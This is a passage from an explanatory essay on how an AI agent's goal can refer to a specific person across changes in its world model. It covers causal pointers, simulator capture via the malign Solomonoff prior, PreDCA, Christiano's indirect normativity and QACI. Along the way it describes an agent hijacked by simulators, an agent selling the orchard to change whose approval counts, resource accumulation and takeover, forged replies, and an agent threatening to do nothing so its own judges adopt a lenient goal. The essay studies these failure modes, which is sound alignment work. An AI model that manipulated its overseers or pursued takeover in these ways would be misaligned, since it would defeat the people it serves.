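Human beings provide some evidence for Christiano's view, since few people lose track of who their mothers are when they learn that everything consists of atoms. But Yudkowsky points out that some people do feel that a universe of atoms has no room for love or even for persons. He thinks this happens because human desires attach to the brain's built-in representation of other people, which simulates them through empathy, and don't automatically attach to a description in terms of atoms. If that's right, most people may cope because learning physics doesn't change the built-in representation. An AI that replaces its whole model has no such representation to rely on unless a designer preserves it.

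Christiano's reply does remove the need for a hand-written definition, but it puts a lot of weight on the training data. Suppose "programmer" could mean the people who wrote the agent's code (C₁) or the people who hold the administrator's password (C₂). After training data D,

P(C₁ | D) / P(C₂ | D) = [P(C₁) / P(C₂)] · [P(D | C₁) / P(D | C₂)]

If the same people did both jobs throughout training, both readings predict the data equally well and the last factor is 1. It stays at 1 however many examples there are, so the agent's prior determines which reading it favors, and the difference starts to matter when someone steals the password.

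The reply also relies on the sensory channel. An agent that identifies its programmers through a particular webcam loses them when somebody replaces the webcam. A definition general enough to survive the replacement has to pick out the programmers in the agent's model of the world, and Arbital's article warns that this may bring the original problem back. Whoever controls the channel also has some control over what the agent relearns. If Ada's niece has answered all the messages since the new model arrived, the agent may well learn to identify the niece instead of Ada.

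Programmers could instead inspect each new model themselves and mark the right variable. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that ontology identification hadn't yet become a practical problem for roughly this reason, since programmers either fixed the representation or kept control of its parameters. Inspection stops working once the model changes faster than people can read it or contains things they don't understand. A procedure that runs without programmers has to look for a description, a cause or an agent.

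### Matching a description

Arbital illustrates description matching with carbon. The program searches the agent's model for clusters of six small parts of one kind, six of a second and six of a third, where each cluster shares parts of the first kind with four similar clusters arranged in a tetrahedron. In today's terms, the parts are electrons, protons and neutrons. The programmers don't need to know which category the agent uses for carbon. When the model changes, they run the same search again.

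They do need to know the representation well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it. The article therefore suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses that people can read, such as networks of causes and effects. Without the restriction, the best predictor of the webcam's output might be a program that simulates a universe, finds a civilisation in it, and induces that civilisation to predict the output. A search for diamonds would then have to decode the civilisation's thoughts to find its concept of diamond.

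Even this careful description of carbon leaves some carbon out. It specifies six neutrons, which makes carbon-12, so the search misses carbon-13, about one per cent of natural carbon. That probably doesn't matter to someone making diamonds. But the writer may have excluded an isotope without ever considering the question, and describing a person involves many more such choices.

Nobody can write down Ada's structure at the level of neurons, so her description has to use human-scale facts, such as "the woman who owns this orchard". Ownership depends on a land registry, a body of law and what various people believe, so a program can't look for it directly as a pattern of particles. The program has to find the registry, the law and the beliefs in the new model before it can find Ada.

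The description also goes out of date. If the agent sells the orchard and then runs the search again, "the woman who owns this orchard" is the buyer. Worse, the agent may foresee this. Suppose Ada would approve of keeping the orchard with probability 0.6 and of selling it with probability 0.3, and the agent knows a woman who would buy it and approve of the sale with probability 0.95. An agent that judges each plan by the approval of whoever the search will find after the plan is carried out compares 0.6 with 0.95 and sells. If the goal refers to the owner on the day of the instruction, the agent compares 0.6 with 0.3 and keeps the orchard.

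So the designer should put a date in the description. The agent can be mistaken about who owned the orchard on 1 March, but it can't change who owned it then. Arbital lists a general analysis of this kind as work still to do. The analysis would show that the agent has no motive to influence the result of the search, and that it treats the identity of what it values as a historical fact.

### Tracing a cause

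A designer who can't describe Ada may still have photographs of her. The agent receives pictures labelled "Ada" and others labelled "not Ada", and searches its causal model for something that helped to produce the first group and not the second. The goal then refers to whatever the agent finds. The photographs stay the same when the model changes, so the agent can repeat the search at any time. This method needs a causal model, a stored set of pictures, and a rule for how far back along the chain of causes to look.

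It is hard to write a rule that finds the same people in a new model. Counting causal links doesn't carry over, because a better model usually has more links in every chain. Arbital proposes a toy version of the problem in which the goal concerns the cause of the cause of the agent's sense data. In a model where Ada reflects light and the light produces the image, Ada is two steps back from the image. An improved model adds a lens and a sensor chip between the light and the image, and then the lens is two steps back.

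The designer could ask for a *kind* of cause instead, but this runs into Devitt's qua problem (*qua* is Latin for "as"). Ada's face, her body and one moment in her life all help to cause each picture, so the causal link alone can't settle which of them the label names. A human speaker settles it by thinking of her *as* a person.

An agent has no such thinking to draw on unless somebody supplies it, but it can rule out some candidates by comparing pictures.

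| Cause the agent may settle on | Data that would separate it from Ada | What goes wrong without such data |
|---|---|---|
| Her face | Pictures from behind, recordings of her voice | The agent serves an actor in a good mask |
| Her body on the day of the picture | Pictures taken decades apart under one label | The agent has nobody to serve once the day is over |
| The person who typed the labels | Pictures that several people labelled independently | Whatever the labeller would call "Ada" counts as Ada |
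| Her living body | None, as long as she has one body and a working mind | The agent goes on serving the body after the mind has gone |

A varied album deals with most of these rows, but not the last. Every photograph of Ada includes her living body, so the two explanations fit every picture equally well. They lead to different answers if she is in a coma or has advanced dementia, or if a computer one day runs a copy of her mind. A designer can describe such cases in advance and label them, but has to choose the labels without help from the photographs.

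The agent could also start from its own code. Arbital suggests that programmers may be easier to find than most things because the agent can look for the agents that caused its code. This doesn't depend on a camera, but the code has many causes. It would have been different without the programmers' teachers, their employer or the people who wrote the compiler, and if another AI produced some of it, that AI is a cause too. In the orchard example, the search would also find the programmers instead of Ada, who didn't write the code but is the person they built the agent to serve.

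### Simulators as the likeliest cause

A causal pointer refers to whatever the agent *believes* caused its data. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes how a distant superintelligence might exploit this by running many copies of the agent and giving them the same experiences as the real one. The agent can't tell whether it is the real one or a copy. If most of the agents with those experiences are copies, the superintelligence is the most likely cause of the keystrokes the agent receives. A goal that refers to the cause of those keystrokes then refers to the superintelligence.

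According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Rolf Nelson proposed a similar idea on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly discusses it as "anthropic capture". Nelson wanted a friendly AI to use it to influence a hostile one.

The agent and the distant superintelligence exchange no signals. The harm comes from the agent's own model of the superintelligence, so the attack works only on an agent that thinks about such beings, expects them to care what happens here, and expects them to choose their actions knowing that it is predicting them. The superintelligence would prefer not to run the copies, as long as the agent still expected them. But running them would use few resources compared with what it would gain from controlling everything the agent's successors will ever reach.

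Suppose a thousand settings fit the agent's data exactly and have equal weight. In one of them Ada typed the instructions, and she wants to keep her trees. In the other 999 a simulator typed them, and it wants the land covered in machinery. The goal is to give whoever typed the instructions what they want, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure:

EU(keep the trees) = 0.001 · 1 + 0.999 · 0 = 0.001

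EU(build the machinery) = 0.001 · 0 + 0.999 · 1 = 0.999

The agent clears the orchard. All thousand agents reason the same way, and 999 of them are right about their situation, but the only one with a real orchard is wrong.

This result depends on the simulators wanting the same thing. If all 999 had different plans, each plan would score 0.001 and tie with Ada's. The result also assumes that success counts equally in every setting, although the real agent's choices affect a whole universe and a copy's affect only a simulation. If Ada's setting counted more than 999 times as much as a simulated one, the agent would keep the trees. An agent that already knew its utility function could therefore act as though it were outside the simulation, because its actions matter most there. But this agent is still trying to learn its utility function from whoever typed the instructions, and in 999 of the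 settings a simulator determines what matters and how much.

### Whether the simulations deserve equal weight

Arguments for taking the simulators seriously usually start from the *Solomonoff prior*, an attempt to give a probability to any string of data (Xu, 2020, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*). It weights each program that could generate the data by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. If each of the 999 simulated settings takes ten more bits to describe than the real one, their combined weight is 999/1024 of the real one's, and the real setting has a probability of about 51 per cent. If each takes twenty more bits instead, that probability is 99.9 per cent. Against a trillion simulations, the real setting needs a description about forty bits shorter than each of theirs to be as likely as all of them combined.

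Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes an argument by Wei Dai that the simulated settings may not need a longer description than the real one. The description of the real setting consists of laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer to one planet. A simulated setting can be described with the same laws, different starting conditions and a pointer to one simulation. The description doesn't have to include the simulators or their technology, because they evolve from the starting conditions.

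Wyeth used to be sceptical because he thought this prior represents correct reasoning, so if it gives serious weight to simulators, people should too. He changed his mind partly because the prior doesn't include the assumption that the reasoner is a physical thing inside the universe. Under the prior, the data could come from the middle of a star or from a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot on an inhabited planet. Simulators are only interested in decision-makers, so a hypothesis that places the data in a simulation can leave out some of those bits.

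He also lists what the attack requires. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since pointing to a very late time adds complexity. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have plenty of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the prior isn't malign "in practice".

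Another objection, from nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), is that the simulators must understand the agent's reasoning well enough to steer it, while having less computing power than that reasoning takes. A commenter agrees that the simulators need a more efficient algorithm, but points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in how much computing power they need. The objection therefore seems to limit the attack without ruling it out.

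The attack may not need this prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest oracle that predicts whether humanity's president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with aliens. By any normal calculation, the president will approve. But once the oracle takes Bostrom's simulation argument into account, it becomes uncertain which president the question refers to. The question depends on a person's later judgement, much as Ada's goal does, so the same uncertainty could change how the agent in the orchard acts.

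Christiano is not very worried about this. In the comments on Arbital's article, he writes that an AI that is 99.999 per cent sure of being in a simulation may make tens of thousands of errors, but he would call this a failure of learning. After wrongly predicting a simulation a hundred times, it should draw the general lesson. The arithmetic partly supports him. If half of the remaining simulators would reveal themselves at each important decision, the probability of the real setting in the example rises from 0.1 per cent to about 51 per cent after ten uneventful decisions, and to 99.9 per cent after twenty.

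But clearing an orchard takes only one decision, and the first decision comes when the real setting still has only 0.1 per cent of the weight. Wei Dai adds that simulators can stop a simulation once they have intervened in it, and use the computing power to start another from the history in which no intervention has happened yet. The simulations' share of the weight then needn't fall at all. Wyeth thinks it would eventually fall, because a prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to interventions at moments that are easy to specify, and those moments become rare, but this could take many years.

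A reply on Arbital points out that if the superintelligence really does run a million copies, the agent's belief that it is probably a copy isn't a mistake, so a safeguard that only corrects false beliefs wouldn't change it.

Yudkowsky recommends stopping most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences. Christiano thinks this is futile for a sophisticated AI, since humans can think of these scenarios. Filtering out simulation hypotheses would require a formal definition of them, and it isn't clear how to write one. Yudkowsky also suggests avoiding designs in which the agent's beliefs about its surroundings are enough to cause a catastrophe. There should be some check that works through a direct signal, such as a switch, because distant simulators can't stop the real programmers from pressing it. A button press could therefore be a good way to stop the agent in the orchard, even though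 it makes a poor goal for that agent.

### Looking for agents

Someone who causes the agent's data also acts on purpose, and a search for that person could use this fact. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

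Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- going right: 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 · 0.1 + 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.30

Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The two numbers swap, and the mouse starts going left. It would also change direction if the experimenter made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the wrong side.

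Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure by pairing every ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which represents how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. For example, the mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and the cheese. An algorithm then uses the pattern of responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

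For Ada, the experiment could be to change the lease so that the rent goes to her niece, tell her, and see whether she still wants to sign. If the agent has a good causal model, it can run the experiment in the model instead of on Ada. The method has an advantage over de Blanc's translation, which could mistake a chatbot trained on Ada's letters for Ada. Kenton and colleagues wouldn't count a trained system whose parameters no longer change as an agent, because it generally doesn't adapt to new consequences. They would count the system together with its training process, just as they count a thermostat together with the people who design it, so the answer depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary. The method could also fail to identify Ada if she were in a coma, because she wouldn't adapt either.

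The procedure also assumes that somebody has already chosen the variables and specified how to measure and set each one. After its model changes, the agent is still trying to find out much of this. Even with the right variables, the procedure only identifies which things are agents. These would include Ada, the niece, the brother, and probably the bank, since one of the paper's own examples is a firm that adjusts its prices to its customers. Something else has to pick out which of these agents is Ada.

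Vanessa Kosoy's proposal PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) also tries to do this. It uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory in which a hypothesis about the universe determines which programs are running. PreDCA works roughly as follows.

1. For each hypothesis, the AI works out which programs are running and which of them are agents.
2. It looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.
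3. It classifies the precursors. If any is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis as a probable case of simulator capture.
4. Among the human precursors it can single out the user as the one in closest causal contact with it. To measure contact, it imagines one party acting at random and calculates how much of this would show up in what the other observes.
5. It infers the user's utility function and acts on it.

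The AI extracts the utility function from the user as she was before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing her afterwards. (QACI, which "Defining a deliberation as a computation and locating its answer" covers, looks for a piece of data instead of a person.)

Steps 1 and 5 use the same measure. For a program G and a utility function U, let *p* be the probability that a random policy would do at least as well by U as G does. Then

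agency of G with respect to U = −log₂ *p* − K(U)

where K(U) is the number of bits it takes to describe U. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as Ada, the first term is 10. Subtracting K(U) keeps the AI from concluding that a table is an agent that is brilliant at being exactly that table, because the goal "be exactly this table" takes a very long description.

This protection can fail once Ada has made enough choices. Suppose all sequences of actions are equally likely under the random policy, and Ada has made *n* yes-or-no choices. For the goal "do exactly what Ada's brain would do", only one sequence in 2ⁿ succeeds, so the first term is *n*. If her brain takes 1,000 bits to describe (a real one would take vastly more), this goal scores *n* − 1,000. Suppose her actual values take 100 bits, and she pursues them imperfectly, so that they score *n*/2 − 100. Her actual values score higher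 until she has made 1,800 choices. After that, the AI concludes that she wants to behave exactly as she does, which nobody could help her with. A different distribution over random policies might avoid the problem, but someone would have to choose that distribution.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* also doubts that even a very capable framework could separate what people want from their many systematic biases. That could lead PreDCA to misjudge Ada after finding her, but it could also fail to find her at all, at any of several steps. The definition of a precursor has a technical gap in the most ordinary case, when a hypothesis already implies that Ada set the agent up. Supposing that she didn't then contradicts the hypothesis, so the definition may fail to detect her. Kosoy suggests also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether she set the agent up.

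Kosoy's defence against simulators depends on the classifier, for which she has no concrete plan. In the example with 999 simulated settings, a classifier that recognises 99 per cent of simulators still leaves about ten of them, and the real setting gets only one eleventh of the weight. The classifier has to catch all 999 to bring the real setting above one half. The simulators also have a reason to place something in each simulation that passes for a human and has their values. Kosoy conjectures that a filter may be unnecessary, because an AI and a user who share a world and see the same things would come to agree about it. But the theorem might also require them to have similar utility functions, and whether the AI ends up with the user's utility function is the question at issue.

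Close causal contact is a questionable way of picking out Ada, too. Kosoy expects the user to stand out because she can see every symbol that the AI displays. In the orchard, the niece, not Ada, reads the screen all day. If the niece also helped set up the agent, she counts as a precursor and the agent identifies her as the user. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident it has identified its precursors, it defers to people only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires. The agent will then heed Ada's objections only if the niece would want it to.

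## Defining a deliberation as a computation and locating its answer

The methods covered so far all have to find Ada, or the role she plays, in the agent's world model. A designer could try to avoid this search by making the goal a number output by a precisely defined computation. The computation is a long deliberation, and its definition contains only mathematics. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody can calculate that number exactly, but the definition picks out only one number, and would pick out the same one even if physicists abandoned the theory of atoms.

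### Christiano's hypothetical person

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences when an agent pursues it without restrictions. He added that he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He and other readers worked through the details in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion thread that he started on LessWrong. The definition has three parts:

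1. *H* is a mathematical description of one person's brain. The designer collects neuroimaging data from the person, and the definition describes a brute-force search for a model that explains the data. H is whatever model that search would find.
2. *T* is a computer with unlimited time and memory. Christiano writes that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would be enough, as would a formal specification of the Python programming language with unlimited memory.
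3. H interacts with T for as long as H likes and then outputs a number, *U*.

The deliberation is defined as a computation that nobody runs. The agent only has to reason about what the computation would probably output, much as a mathematician can estimate how many primes are below a huge number without listing them.

If the scans are Ada's, the hypothetical Ada finds herself in front of T. Christiano expects that one of the first things she would do is create an extremely pleasant environment to work in. She might then create a community of emulations of herself or others, or of people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth, to work with. Together they would work out what should happen in the real world and how U should depend on it.

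In the first section, the agent's utility function took a state of the world as its input. U has no input at all, so the agent's task is to choose the action *a* that maximises

E[U | the agent does *a*]

Since U isn't defined on an ontology, a change of ontology can't make it undefined. But mathematical constants don't normally depend on what anybody does. The number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is the same whether or not the agent sells the orchard.

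U depends on the sale only if the deliberators arrange for it to. They can use T to simulate worlds like ours, find the agent in them, see what it does, and output a higher number if they approve. The simulated agent runs the same program as the real one, so it makes the same choice, and the real agent's choice therefore determines what the deliberators will see. This works only if the agent has a decision theory that accounts for such connections. Christiano had *updateless decision theory* in mind, but he had doubts about whether particular versions of it could support the inferences the plan needs.

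One participant in the thread described the arrangement as a trade. The agent can change our world but cares only about the computation, and the people in the computation care about our world but can't affect it. So they give the agent a high number in exchange for a good world.

### Where the world comes back in

The definition of U still depends on the world through the data that determine H. If the hospital mixed up two files, H models somebody else, and nobody could detect the mistake from the mathematics alone.

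Even with the right scans, the search could find the wrong kind of program. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned about definitions of a person that rely on finding the shortest program that reproduces some data. Suppose that a direct description of Ada's brain takes 10¹⁵ bits, while the laws of physics, the starting conditions of the universe and a pointer to her scanner take 10,000 bits altogether. The search would then choose the shorter program, which describes the whole universe. It reproduces the scans perfectly but has no obvious place to connect T. The definition needs a model of Ada that can respond to things she never saw, such as an infinitely powerful computer.

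The agent's beliefs about U also depend on what it knows about the world. One participant in the thread illustrated this by changing the definition slightly. A *cryptographic hash* is a fixed-length string, easy to compute from some data but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the designer replaces the neuroimaging data with its hash and adds an instruction to search all possible data for the match. If the hash is long enough to avoid collisions, H is the same as before, and so is U. People who know where the hash came from can still be fairly sure that torturing someone would lower U. The agent can't work this out from the definition, because it can't reverse the hash.

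Christiano's proposal addresses this. If the agent recognises that people are good at predicting other people, it can use their predictions or ask them. The participant replied that the agent would first need a usable model of a human, and that it was unclear what the agent could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

The hash also seems to bring back the problem of finding Ada. To benefit from asking people, the agent has to believe that the hidden data came from a person, so it has to judge what caused part of its own code. This is the causal search of the previous section, and it can go wrong in the same ways, including through simulators. The proposal still helps, because misidentifying the source of the data gives the agent a false belief about U without changing U. Better evidence would correct that belief, so by the rough test in the first section, the mistake is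 an error about the right goal rather than a failure of reference.

The agent could do a lot of damage before it gets that evidence. In the thread, one participant worried that it might use up the universe to compute U. Another coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but so complicated that the system takes a long time to work out what it implies. Until then, the system has no moral guidance and may accumulate resources. A third thought that an agent clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so non-destructively, and worried more that an agent with realistic computing power wouldn't manage to do anything at all.

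### What the hypothetical person might conclude

The thread also contains many objections to the deliberation itself. One participant compared it to kidnapping someone and making them spend the rest of their life on a moral question, and said the person might well give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would allow a very comfortable life. Others thought the comfort could also be a problem, since someone who can create any companions or entertainment they like has a strong incentive to put off the work.

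Christiano worried that a person who wakes up next to an apparently infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that they were hypothetical. He expected this realisation to change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people, so it could presumably change Ada's.

Selfish values cause a more direct problem of reference. Suppose Ada cares a lot about her own comfort. The hypothetical Ada has the same values, but when she thinks "my comfort", she means the comfort of the woman in the computation. One participant suggested that the simulated people might therefore make the AI value them instead of the biological people, and thought coherent extrapolated volition had the same problem. The designer could ask the hypothetical Ada to act on behalf of the woman in the scanner, but it isn't clear why she would agree if she is selfish.

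U is also undefined if Ada accidentally starts a program that never finishes, because then there is no output. Christiano suggests a safety net that would let her run anything that takes less than, say, a million years. But he eventually wants her to be able to run programs that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, so a fixed limit won't work, and he writes that a complete safety net runs into unresolvable problems with self-reference. Another participant proposed giving T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever halt, but that makes U even harder for the agent to reason about.

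What goes into H also matters. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every simplification in a model of a brain is a hidden moral decision. Its author reports being less charitable and less analytical when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to feel hungry may be part of what makes people care about others.

*25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* makes the related complaint that simulating an entire person brings all of their biases into the deliberation, and recommends identifying the person's normative reasoning and extrapolating only that. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano has only formalised how to hand the work to simulated people, and hasn't explained how to extrapolate anyone's values.

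Christiano would probably accept the second complaint, since he recommends delegating the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". The first is harder to dismiss, but the proposed remedy makes the problem of reference worse. A designer can point a scanner at Ada's brain, but extrapolating only her normative reasoning requires first specifying which parts of the brain's activity are normative reasoning and which are bias.

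### Judging actions instead of worlds

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares two questions a designer could put to an idealised process of reflection:

U(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be

U′(*a*) = how good I would judge the action *a* to be

With U, the designer still has to specify which worlds are possible, how likely each is, and what it means for an action to bring one about, whereas U′ makes all of that part of the reflection. Actions are also easier to think about than worlds. Ada already understands leasing an orchard, but to judge an entire possible world, she might have to think for so long that she became a very different person.

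The deliberators do then have to predict what each action would lead to. Christiano doesn't think this is a big obstacle, because U′ only has to be as wise as the agent. If Ada would like the lease for a reason the agent can't foresee, that reason can't guide the agent anyway. He is less sure whether U′ would suit the internal workings of a highly capable AI, which may not consist of scoring each possible action and choosing the best.

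### Question and answer as files

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", also requires scores for actions. Leake and Persson developed it at Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation. It uses a stretch of history rather than a model of a brain. The stretch runs from the moment a computer contains a certain file to the moment an answer appears.

Suppose the computer is Ada's laptop. Before anyone starts the agent, a designer stores a large file of random digits on it. This file is the "question" *q*, but its only purpose is to be so unusual that nothing else in the universe is likely to match it. The agent's goal depends on what *would* have happened if the file had contained a real question *q′*, such as "return a good scoring of actions". Ada would have opened the file, thought about the question for a while and saved a reply. The agent tries to take the action that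 her reply would score highest.

The mathematics works as follows.

1. *Candidate universes.* The definition considers every possible starting state α of a *universal quantum Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any quantum algorithm. One of these states should produce our physics. Each α gives rise to a distribution over later *world-states*.
2. *Observations.* The designer supplies two very large pieces of data, μ₁ from before anyone generated the question file and μ₂ from after that but before the agent's launch. They should be detailed enough to distinguish our world from all the others.
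3. *Decoding.* A program *f* splits a world-state into two parts, which are the file and everything else. Leake and Persson write τ for everything else.
4. *Re-encoding.* A program *g* takes a file and τ and puts them back together into a world-state.
5. *Counterfactual insertion.* Applying *g* to *q′* and τ gives a world in which the laptop contains the real question and everything else is the same.
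6. *The answer.* The definition looks for a signed reply in the future of that world.
7. *Scoring.* It reads the reply as a mathematical formula that gives each available action a score from 0 to 1. It then combines the scores from every universe and every location that fits, and the agent takes the action that it expects to have the highest combined score.

If a world-state has just eight digits, 01101100, and the third and fourth are the file, then *f* returns the file 10 and the remainder 01··1100. Given the file 00 and the same remainder, *g* returns 01001100. The definition accepts a pair of programs only if, for every possible file that *g* inserts, *f* then returns that file and the unchanged remainder.

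Nobody has to write *f* and *g*, because the definition covers all programs of the right type, just as it covers all universes, and gives them different weights. So the designer doesn't need to know whether the world consists of atoms, fields or something undiscovered, since some pair of programs will extract the file in any case.

Ada doesn't appear in these steps. The definition refers to whatever would turn *q′* into a reply, which is Ada only because she would be the one reading the file. If her niece had borrowed the laptop that week, the definition would refer to the niece's deliberation instead.

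Ada doesn't have to settle everything in one sitting. Her formula can use α, the location of the question and the other background variables, so she can put another question to the same process. In effect, she can reply "show me these notes and ask me again", and the next Ada starts from the notes. The notes have to fit into the file, because every inserted question must have the same length as *q*. This deliberation can consist of many ordinary weeks, whereas Christiano's hypothetical person might live for ages inside a computer.

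### How the definition weighs locations

For each pair of programs, the weight of a location is roughly

simplicity of *f* and *g* × closeness in time × shared past ÷ run time

Simplicity falls as the programs take more information to describe. The run time is the number of steps *g* takes to insert a file plus the number *f* takes to read it back. Shared past measures how much history the original world has in common with the world containing the replacement file. The full definition averages this over all possible replacement files.

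Take two candidate locations that are equal in closeness and shared past. The first has a simplicity of 2⁻²⁰ and a run time of 100. The second has a simplicity of 2⁻¹⁸ and a run time of 10,000.

(2⁻²⁰ ÷ 100) ÷ (2⁻¹⁸ ÷ 10,000) = 2⁻² × 100 = 25

The programs for the second location are four times as simple but take a hundred times as long to run, so the first location wins by 25 to 1. A difference in shared past can reverse this. If inserting a file at the first location produces a world with only 2 per cent as much shared past as inserting one at the second, the ratio becomes 25 × 0.02 = 0.5, and the second location wins by 2 to 1.

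Winning by 25 to 1 isn't always enough. Suppose that the first location contains Ada's real reply, which gives the lease 0.90 and keeping the orchard 0.88. The second contains a stranger's reply, which gives the lease 0 and keeping the orchard 1. Averaging the scores with weights of 25/26 and 1/26 gives

lease: (25 × 0.90 + 0) ÷ 26 ≈ 0.865

keep: (25 × 0.88 + 1) ÷ 26 ≈ 0.885

The agent keeps the orchard, against Ada's preference. The stranger can move a score by at most about 0.04, so this happens only when Ada is nearly indifferent. But a large set of possible actions could contain many near-ties, and an adversary could look for them.

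Leake and Persson haven't settled on averaging. They also consider *Rose bargaining*, a way to combine preferences that should make it harder for one scoring function to gain influence by threatening another.

### What each safeguard should stop

Leake and Persson explain that the timing rule is there to stop attackers who produce their own copies of a file. The other purposes in this table are inferences from how the formula works.

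| Safeguard | What it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by simplicity | Programs with the file's contents written into them, which could "find" it in any world | Several simple programs may read the same world differently |
| Dividing by run time | Short programs that do an enormous amount of work to manufacture the file | A forger can choose a format that is quick to read |
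| Using only the closest match in time | Copies that somebody makes later, however many there are | The rule applies to each pair of programs separately |
| Weighting by shared past | Insertions that rewrite history, so that someone else owns the laptop | Small changes that still affect who replies |
| Requiring μ₂ to come after the question | Questions that the agent plants after its launch | Questions that someone else planted earlier |
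| Requiring a signature on the reply | Stray data that happens to look like an answer | Anyone who can compute the signature can sign |

The signature distinguishes the reply from other strings of the same length. Without it, the definition would match an enormous number of strings across the whole future of the counterfactual world. The signature is a *hash* of the reply together with the question, placed in front of the reply. It is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes, so no string will carry the right one by accident. The hash function also has to require a lot of computation, which should keep *f* from producing a fake reply with a valid signature, since computing the hash would add to *f*'s run time.

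A valid reply doesn't show who wrote it, because anyone, including the agent, can produce one if they know the question and have enough computing power. Leake and Persson hope to find a more formal way of checking that the computation doesn't take place inside *f*, *g* or the agent.

A late forgery can still win on the other factors. Closeness falls with roughly the square of the time between question and answer, so if Ada replies after one week and a forger after ten, the forged reply loses a factor of 100. But if the forger stores it in a format that a program can read a hundred times as fast as Ada's, the faster reading cancels that loss. If the programs that read it are also one bit simpler, the forged reply wins by 2 to 1. The timing rule doesn't prevent this, because it only compares files that the same pair of programs can read.

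Several parts of the definition are still placeholders. Leake and Persson list properties that the hash function should have without choosing a function. They assume a suitable measure of simplicity and a reasonable way to encode mathematical objects as strings, but specify neither. They sketch the physics and describe only in general terms what μ₁ and μ₂ should contain. They also assume an AI that is good at guessing which action has a high score.

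One critic has also pointed out that the language in which Ada writes her formula has to be weaker than the language that defines QACI. Otherwise her reply could be "score the lease 1 if this whole process scores it below one half, and 0 otherwise", and no score would be correct. A hierarchy of definitions, each of which can only refer to the ones below it, would avoid the contradiction, but somebody would have to decide how far up the hierarchy to go.

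### An agent that influences its own judges

Both proposals ask people to deliberate about what an agent should do, so those people will think about the agent. In the 2012 thread, one participant warned that this could let the agent use *acausal control* to make the hypothetical person output a definition that is easy to maximise. The agent needs no signal to do this. The same program produces its decision and the deliberators' prediction of that decision, so the agent can affect the prediction by how it decides.

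For example, suppose Christiano's deliberators are choosing between a strict and a lenient rule for U. If the agent does its best under the strict rule, it scores 0.6 and produces an outcome worth 0.9 to Ada. Under the lenient rule, it can score 1 with mediocre work worth 0.3 to her. If the deliberators simulate the agent and find that it would do nothing under the strict rule, their choice is between outcomes worth 0 and 0.3 to Ada. They therefore choose the lenient rule, and the agent scores 1 instead of 0.6. An agent that foresees this has a reason to adopt a policy of doing nothing under the strict rule.

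At first, the participant thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the agent can't control deliberators who don't listen to it. On this view, the deliberation should take no outside input, and the people in it should avoid running the agent for the same reason they should avoid running any other dangerous AI. The first participant thought this was a good point.

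Taken literally, though, the reply leaves the agent with no reason to choose one action over another. If nobody in the computation ever considers what the agent does, U is the same number whatever it does. In the replier's more careful version, the agent is supposed to affect the value of U, but it shouldn't affect the researchers who write the definition of U. They would settle on a rule without looking at the agent, then apply the rule to its behaviour.

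It isn't clear that they would stick to this. Knowing how the agent would respond to each rule helps them choose a good one. Christiano expects that once the deliberators are powerful enough they *will* let the agent in, "because this is how you control it". He notes that they can watch the agent reasoning about them while they decide how to reward it. They might recognize the refusal as a threat and choose the strict rule anyway, in which case refusing would gain the agent nothing. That depends on whether people with a lot of time and computing power get good at resisting threats. A participant in another LessWrong thread, *An argument against indirect normativity*, agrees that the approach is vulnerable to "basilisks", scenarios where merely thinking about a powerful agent lets it blackmail you.

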